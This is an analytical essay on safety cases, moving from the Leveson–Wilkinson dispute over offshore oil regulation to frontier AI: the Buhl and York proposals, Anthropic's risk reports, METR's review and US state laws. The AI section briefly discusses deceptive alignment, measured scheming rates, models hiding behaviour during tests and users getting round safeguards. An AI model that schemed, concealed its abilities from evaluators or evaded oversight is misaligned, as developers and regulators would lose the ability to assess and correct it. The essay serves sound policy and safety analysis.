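She does not say what the rates were higher than. She may have meant that offshore work is more dangerous than flying or serving in a submarine, which is plausible, but the reason could be the danger of drilling for oil rather than the safety case regime. Americans were drilling offshore without safety cases when the Macondo well blew out. To show that the regime was responsible, she would have to compare the North Sea with offshore industries that have no such regime, or with its own record before 1993.

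Figures for the first comparison were available. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* describes a chart, from the presidential commission's report on Macondo, that used three sources to compare deaths per 100 million hours worked.

| Source of the data | Years | Comparison with Europe |
|---|---|---|
| International Association of Drilling Contractors | 2004–09 | US rate five times as high |
| International Association of Oil & Gas Producers | 2004–09 | North American rate nearly four times as high |
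| International Regulators' Forum | 2007–09 | US rate eight times as high |

All three suggest the opposite of what Leveson claimed. The chart was in the report's eighth chapter, and she had testified that she helped write the report, "particularly Chapter 8". She may have had no part in making the chart, but she was well placed to know about it.

The figures may overstate the gap because, according to the National Academies, American reporting of hours worked was apparently inconsistent or incomplete before 2010. If companies had reported only half their hours, the calculated death rate would be double the true one. That would not explain the whole gap, since three-quarters of the hours would have to be missing to account for a fourfold difference, and seven-eighths for an eightfold one. "Europe" also includes Norway, which has goal-setting rules but does not require a safety case in the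 British sense, so the chart is at most evidence for goal-setting over the American approach of the time.

The choice of what to count also matters. Oceana (2019), an environmental campaign group, noted that at the time of the disaster the American offshore industry had the highest reported death rate among its international peers but the fewest reported injuries. It took this as a sign that companies under-reported injuries, which are easier to hide than deaths. Someone comparing only injuries would have concluded that the American system was the safest. Hazards, a workplace safety campaign magazine, pointed out that the British figures published in December 2010 left out 17 deaths in "offshore related travel incidents" the year before. A fair comparison would count such deaths for every country or for none.

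The most serious weakness of the commission's chart is that deaths per hour mostly measure the wrong risk. They include deaths from falls and crushed limbs, while safety case regimes exist mainly to prevent explosions and blowouts. Wilkinson warned that personal injury figures do not track the risk of a major accident. Leveson gave the same warning in her testimony and criticised oil companies for confusing the two, so neither of them should put much weight on the chart.

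Leaks of oil and gas are a better guide, because major accidents often begin with a leak, but the evidence from them is mixed. The CSB's staff, in *Response to Board questions regarding the effectiveness of safety case* (2014), reported that HSE's database of more than 4,000 offshore leaks since 1992 showed a decline. Norway's count fell between 2007 and 2010. According to the trade association Oil & Gas UK, leaks fell by roughly half over three years and then started to rise again, for reasons it was still investigating. Hazards reported an earlier rise in British leaks, from 61 to 85 in a year. Steve Walker, the head of HSE's offshore division, said he was "particularly disappointed, and concerned".

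That rise was probably not just chance, though it could have been. If leaks happen independently and the underlying rate had stayed the same, the difference between two such counts would typically be about

√(61 + 85) ≈ 12.

The actual difference was 24, and a difference at least that large would occur about one year in twenty. In any case, the leak figures cannot show whether the regime works, because they begin in 1992, only a year before the regulations took effect, and so provide almost no earlier data for comparison. Wilkinson was right that Leveson had not supported her claim, but the figures he recommended could not have refuted it, since they begin even later, in the late 1990s, and cover only Britain.

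Some defenders have overstated the evidence for safety cases. Zotov (2021) wrote in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that since the North Sea adopted its safety case regime, "the previously recurring major accidents have ceased". But the CSB's staff mention a 2012 blowout at the Elgin installation, which had a safety case. Even a record with no major accidents would be weak evidence that the regime works, because such accidents are so rare.

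Leveson was later more cautious than in her paper. In January 2014 she wrote that linking countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety was "dicey at best", and that Britain's excellent workplace safety record predated its safety cases by at least a century. She was right, and her warning applies to her sentence about offshore oil. It also applies to SUBSAFE, which she cited in the same message as an example of an industry with one of the best records and no safety cases.

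Better evidence would need a study designed for the purpose. Acheampong et al. found that managers in the British offshore industry credit the regulations with some reduction in injuries, deaths and leaks, but that researchers had done very little analysis of the link. The CSB's board wanted an expert panel to assess the data for refineries. Its staff advised against one, partly because a similar panel, which BP funded after its Texas City disaster, had cost about $30 million, and they offered the leak figures instead.

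### What a regulator can and cannot correct

Wilkinson's main complaint was that Leveson had neglected the regulator, on whom his own answer to bias depends. In March 2014, a British lead inspector for onshore sites told visiting CSB staff that he rejected almost every safety report the first time a company submitted it. He and the company then negotiated over how to reduce the risks, and the staff heard that this negotiation was more valuable than the report. Inspectors spent about 70% of their time on inspections and inspected each refinery 10 to 15 times a year.

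If this is typical, a regime can make plants safer even when companies write mediocre arguments, because much of the benefit comes from the inspector's questions. Wilkinson's view of the regime and Leveson's view of the arguments could then both be right. A less flattering explanation is that companies send in careless first drafts because they know the inspector will tell them what to fix. In that case the regulator is doing some of the thinking that the company is legally required to do.

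Even a good regulator cannot remove all the bias. An inspector can ask why 400 tests are enough, but may never think of a test that nobody ran. Kelly (2011) observed that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and gave this as a reason to demand an explicit argument. This gap in knowledge is also a reason to doubt that regulators will notice what the argument leaves out. Chambers, who had worked on large railway projects, thought a regulator was unlikely to find a problem buried in the details and would do better to look for gross departures from good practice.

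Leveson did raise the problem of regulators in 2014, when she complained that people on the mailing list kept ignoring how hard it would be to find American officials who could evaluate such arguments and a government that would pay for them. This is close to Steinzor's objection, and evidence from California supports it. The state office that enforced process safety rules had seven inspectors for nearly 1,700 sites, or about 240 each. Only one member of staff, including the manager, had a technical degree. The office had carried out three planned inspections at Chevron's refinery before the fire, without issuing a citation or a fine.

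The CSB's staff answered with examples from the American nuclear industry. Nearly all the technical staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had master's degrees, and about a quarter had doctorates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave new inspectors about two years of training and recovered at least 90% of its budget from fees. The United States can therefore produce regulators of the quality Wilkinson wants when it chooses to pay for them. Leveson's "infeasibility" is a prediction about politics. She may be right, and would be if a state passed a safety case law before hiring the staff it needed.

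Wilkinson also said that her recommendations were sensible but already familiar to experienced practitioners, and that mature regimes such as Britain's had mostly put them into practice. It is easy to accept that practitioners knew them, but doubtful that regimes had mostly adopted them, at least outside the offshore industry he knew. Writing in Britain in 2025, Hawkins found many more examples of safety cases being used ineffectively than of good practice, and named bias, late assurance and paperwork as the problems to solve. He gave no count, but he works on safety cases professionally and had no reason to disparage them.

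### Common ground

The two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Hopkins cited Leveson's 2011 paper when he explained why someone independent must challenge a safety case. That also weakens Wilkinson's complaint a little, because Leveson evidently did discuss the need for challenge, even if she said less than he wanted about who should provide it.

They also agree on who should be responsible for safety. Leveson testified that it is much more effective to give companies the primary responsibility and have regulators oversee them, except where companies are unable or unwilling to take it on. The CSB similarly described the safety case as "more than a written document" and said it makes the company responsible for continually reducing the risk of major accidents. The measures Leveson listed for offshore drilling included the presidential commission's proposal that companies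 have a safety management system before they could get a permit. An official who had to judge whether that system was adequate would be doing part of a British assessor's job.

Some differences remain. Leveson wanted stronger industry standards, written by an independent body like the one that serves American aviation rather than by the oil industry's own institute. She also wanted oil companies to inspect each other, as nuclear operators began to do after the Three Mile Island accident, with insurance cover depending partly on the results. Wilkinson and Hopkins accepted standards but wanted each company to explain to a regulator why its own choices were good enough. A country could combine the two approaches if it covered the cost of each.

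Leveson attacks the safety case as an argument, as a document and as a regulatory regime. Most other writers concentrate on one of these, and several criticise current practice in order to improve it.

| Who | Target | Attack or defence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson | All three | Attack | Bias weakens the argument, paperwork displaces safety work, and regulators cannot cope |
| Wassyng and colleagues | Argument | Attack | An argument made for one system is hard to judge |
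| Graydon and Holloway | Argument | Attack | Formulas for confidence can give implausible results |
| Hobbs, of BlackBerry QNX | Argument | Attack on GSN | The notation may encourage confirmation bias |
| Kelly | Argument | Defence | Readers cannot judge evidence while the reasoning stays implicit |
| Hawkins | Argument | Defence | Authors can reduce bias by challenging each step as they write |
| Rushby | Argument | Defence | Standards also rest on an argument, which nobody has written down |
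| Conlin and colleagues | Report | Attack | Companies describe their controls without justifying them |
| Haddon-Cave | Report | Attack, but would keep it | People produce documents in place of safety work |
| Fingleton | Report | Attack, but would keep it | Reports have become too long and technical |
| Steinzor | Regime | Attack | An underfunded regulator cannot test what companies submit |
| Sujan and colleagues | Regime | Neither | No good evidence shows that it works better than the alternatives |
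| Hopkins | Regime | Defence | It works if a competent, independent regulator can reject the case |
| Wilkinson | Regime | Defence | Rigorous challenge by a regulator is the answer to bias |
| CSB staff | Regime | Defence | Regulators could reject weak safeguards before an accident |
| Habli and colleagues | Argument and report | Neither | Researchers should test how safety cases are supposed to help |

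## Safety cases for frontier AI

Leveson and Wilkinson debated safety cases for oil platforms and refineries, where engineers know roughly what can burn or explode. A safety case for frontier AI is harder to write because developers only partly understand how their models work and users can ask the models for almost anything.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) nevertheless proposed that developers write safety cases. They defined a safety case as a report that gives a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in particular circumstances. This is the second sense, the safety case as document, and the document contains the argument, which is the first sense. They considered having either a company or a regulator judge the report, and left the choice open.

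They also sketched a safety case for an imaginary model. Its objective was that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths should stay below one in ten million a year. Nobody could check this from experience. To be 95% confident of it, a developer would need about

3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million

years of use without such an event. Everything therefore depends on the reasoning that connects tests of the model to the objective. In the sketch, that reasoning was an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer picks dangerous abilities, sets a limit for each, and tests that the model stays below it.

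Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved. A developer would then have to argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues thought there were not yet well-established methods for showing either.

Buhl and colleagues described several ways to use safety cases in regulation. The strictest was the nuclear and offshore approach, in which a company needs approval before it can go ahead. A milder option was to make companies submit safety cases to officials who could not block a release but could learn from reading them. The researchers thought safety cases suited the AI industry because it changes quickly, has only a few rich developers, and knows more about its models than regulators do. This difference in knowledge also counts against safety cases, since officials who know less than the company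 may not notice a bad argument. Buhl and colleagues accepted that using safety cases might be inadvisable until regulators had the capacity to review them.

Interest grew quickly. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies.

### Two proposals from York

Some engineers who already worked on safety cases were unhappy with the AI work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. If so, they point out, the main justification for the AI work fails, because AI researchers recommend safety cases on the grounds that other industries use them, and those industries use something different. That justification was already weak, because Sujan and colleagues found little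 evidence that safety cases work in those industries.

Their main complaint is that most of the AI proposals start too late, justifying the release of a finished model on the ground that tests found nothing wrong with it. An aeroplane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash when tested. A developer's equivalent decisions might include removing weapons research from the training data, or asking before training starts whether a new design would make the model's reasoning unreadable. Leveson made much the same objection to late assurance in other industries, and it is stronger here because a developer that finds a fault in a finished model may already have spent a great deal of money training it.

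Some of their other complaints are weaker. They criticise a published template for supporting the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence alone, and no argument connecting the two. That is a gap, but Kelly's diagram for the industrial press has the same one. They also object to a proposal that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, because Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases and the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. This shows only that the AI researchers used the term differently. A second document arguing that the model is dangerous could still be a good idea, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something very like it.

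Feakins and colleagues then work through their own case in GSN. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim, the case addresses two hazardous events. The first is that the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

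The weapons branch of the safety case starts with the training data, from which the model learns about weapons and which is too large for anyone to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds more, in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then does so and records the decision.

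The case covers the whole life of a model, as the three wanted, but it deals with only two of many hazards, and its evidence comes from published research on various models and techniques. A paper showing that filtering training data can work does not show that a particular company did it, or did enough of it. As an illustration, the diagram can't be expected to settle such questions, but a company that copied it would still have to supply most of the warrants.

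A safety case also has to justify the size of the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. If a model met a million comparable situations a day (an invented figure), a rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 cases of scheming daily.

They use ALARP to make that decision. They note that the harm appears infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of wiping out humanity, and they offer ALARP as a way round this. It is hard to see how it helps. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost can be grossly disproportionate and the company must take every measure that reduces the risk, including not releasing the model. ALARP gives a usable answer only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe.

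A year earlier, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) had made a different complaint in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). The frontier proposals consider a model's abilities in isolation, but safety depends on where people use the system. Even if a developer showed that its model cannot help terrorists, a hospital could still kill a patient by trusting the same model's advice on doses.

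The BIG Argument has four linked parts. The first covers ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The second covers the whole system around the AI, such as a hospital ward or a ship. The third covers models built for one purpose, and the fourth covers general-purpose models. An engineer should be able to trace a harm at the top of the argument down to a measurement at the bottom.

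One of its examples is a model that recommended drug doses for treating sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of one drug could harm the patient. The researchers found that the model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The researchers then changed the model's training to penalise such changes, and the figure fell to 8%. A reader can trace the hazard to the training rule and its result, and can see that the remaining rate, still more than twice the clinicians', needs to be justified.

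Nobody can make a complete safety case for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know every use. Habli and colleagues therefore divide the work. Developers should show with high confidence that a model lacks abilities that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests. The safety of a particular use can be assessed only after somebody has defined that use. This division is sensible, but it requires two organisations to make safety arguments about the same model, and the one using it, such as a hospital, may know very little about how the developer trained it.

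The two York proposals are more compatible than their criticisms suggest. The 2025 paper widens the argument to include the model's surroundings, and the 2026 paper extends it back in time. Habli helped to write both, so they are not independent. For its general-purpose part, the BIG Argument redraws a structure by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose work the 2026 paper criticises. Neither proposal gives a new reason to believe that a very capable model is safe. The BIG Argument's main example of evidence about a frontier model is a government test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found that determined users could get round its safeguards.

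### What the companies publish

| Document | Published by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Anthropic and OpenAI | Tests of a model, published when the company releases it |
| Framework report | Google DeepMind | One model, assessed under the company's safety framework |
| Risk report | Anthropic | All the company's models, including unreleased ones, and its protections against misuse and theft |

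System cards mostly report what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* also estimates how much harm the model could add, and calls the estimates "highly uncertain". According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Framework Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before any model goes into broad use. This approval is a form of acceptance, but the company is accepting its own argument, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod.

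Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a published safety argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report on whether the company's models might act against its wishes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then required regular risk reports, which the company expects to publish every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered the situation as of February. Anthropic wrote it to carry out its own policy and said it would deal separately with any legal duties that went further, including those under California's SB 53.

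In its February report, Anthropic considered the risk "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by its models and for known chemical and biological weapons, and low but substantially uncertain for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic does not call the report a safety case, but parts of it list numbered claims, with evidence under each, that lead to the conclusion that the risk is acceptably low.

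### Tracing one claim to its evidence

The section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report is a good test because METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked it in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A model that could do research by itself might speed up progress in dangerous fields faster than anyone could respond. Anthropic argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to do this. The table sets out Anthropic's argument from the top-level claim down, with the main gap METR found at each step.

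| Claim | What supports it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | The model cannot fully automate research in key fields | A model could speed research up enormously while people still chose its direction |
| It cannot do so in any key field | It cannot do so in AI research, which should come first | Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would come first |
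| It cannot do so in AI research | Staff did not think it could soon replace an entry-level researcher | The lowest answer on the survey covered every probability from 0 to 50% |
| The staff were right | 16 people answered, and Anthropic questioned some of them again | It went back only to people whose answers implied a higher risk |

Anthropic relied on a survey because its models had become too capable for most of its tests of independent work, much as Buhl and colleagues had predicted for inability arguments. Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

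METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

A reader can trace the claim to its evidence and see that the evidence is weak. This is better than most of the reports Kelly complained about, where nobody could have said which step of the argument had failed. But the public can see only a summary of the survey. METR knew the wording of the questions because Anthropic shared them privately.

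The August report is longer and its reasoning is more explicit. It runs to 186 pages and covers three threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many later claims would fail if this one did. Probably few of the industrial reports that Conlin and colleagues criticised made it so clear which of their claims depended on others.

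Mowshowitz objects most to the claim that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The argument about misalignment rules out eight ways a model could cause disaster. But ruling out eight dangers that a company has prepared for is little evidence about those it has not thought of, which is the old problem of the incomplete hazard list. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes a large omission of this kind. Cyberattacks have no chapter or rating of their own, although they influenced the report's changes more than any other subject did.

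The August report also revealed an error in the evidence from February, when Anthropic had listed automatic filters that block help with biological weapons among its protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those filters had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Nimrod safety case likewise relied on a fire suppression system that the aircraft lacked where it was needed. The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic's filters existed and it disclosed the gap itself. Still, nobody could have found the gap by reading the February report, however clearly it was argued.

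### What the laws require

American states have so far focused on publication. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's law will require much the same of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but will give them only 72 hours to report. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

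The U.S. federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report that December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including why they consider its risks acceptable.

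| Law or commitment | Argument that the model is safe | Published document | Outside check | Regulator's acceptance before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Safety framework | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Safety framework | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Safety framework | Annual audit from 2028 | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, sent to the AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | No |
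| White House Accord | None reported | None reported | Outside auditor | None reported |

None of the five is a safety case regime in Hopkins's sense, because none has a regulator who accepts or rejects the company's case, the third feature he lists. The EU code comes closest. It resembles Britain's COMAH rules for chemical plants, which also do not include formal acceptance by the regulator.

An audit is a weaker check than acceptance if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who writes about AI risk, calls the companies' current safety policies "extremely weak and vague" in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). A company could comply fully with such a policy and still take a serious risk. Cullen heard a similar complaint about railway audits that checked procedures and neglected their substance.

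Acceptance by a regulator could also take too long. HSE allows its inspectors 180 days to assess a new production platform, which is at least as long as the gap Anthropic expects between risk reports. At that pace, a regulator would often be judging a model that its developer had already replaced. It could work faster with more staff, or assess a company's methods in advance and look only at what had changed in each model. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the regulator use safety cases for the newest models and turn the best practices it sees into fixed rules for later ones.

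### Voluntary cases and outside scrutiny

The objection about bias applies to a voluntary case as much as to one the law requires. Greenblatt thinks writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement because they have to argue that a model is safe. The pressure to do so is worse if everyone knows the company will go ahead anyway. Greenblatt would rather have companies publish the strongest evidence for and against danger, and would accept a report that reached no conclusion about the level of risk.

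Anthropic's survey suggests that a new name is not enough to remove the bias. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that the company was using it to help decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. BlackBerry QNX's engineers learned more by asking when people had not followed a rule than by asking whether they followed it. Anthropic could similarly have asked its staff for the best example of the model doing a researcher's job.

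Steinzor's objection that an underfunded regulator cannot judge what companies submit has less force here, because in four of the five schemes no regulator has to judge an argument. The same worry now applies to auditors and outside reviewers. METR had the expertise to find the gaps, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. Anthropic did not use the veto and asked for no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. According to Mowshowitz, the trust that oversees Anthropic had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

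Supporters of voluntary safety cases think writing out the argument improves a company's own decisions. Buhl and colleagues expect it to expose gaps in the reasoning and show managers what would happen if a safeguard failed. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of risk reports but came to favour them because Anthropic disclosed many problems it could have kept quiet about.

Critics argue that such documents make a company look careful although no one has tested their claims. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases will become what Haddon-Cave called paper safety. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest rules, finds that they still rely on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Even Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in its August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

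Greenblatt opposes safety cases but gives the best argument for them. Evidence about powerful models may be scarce, and a company can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass it. This lack of evidence counts against release if the company has to show that its model is safe, but in favour of release if critics have to show that it is dangerous. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases that nobody acts on.

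The first view would be easier to believe if writing one of these reports had visibly changed a decision. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic's reports inform its release decisions but do not dictate them. The August report disclosed a more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Writing the report may have influenced that decision, but Mowshowitz suggests several other possible reasons, including that Anthropic may have built the model only for its own research.
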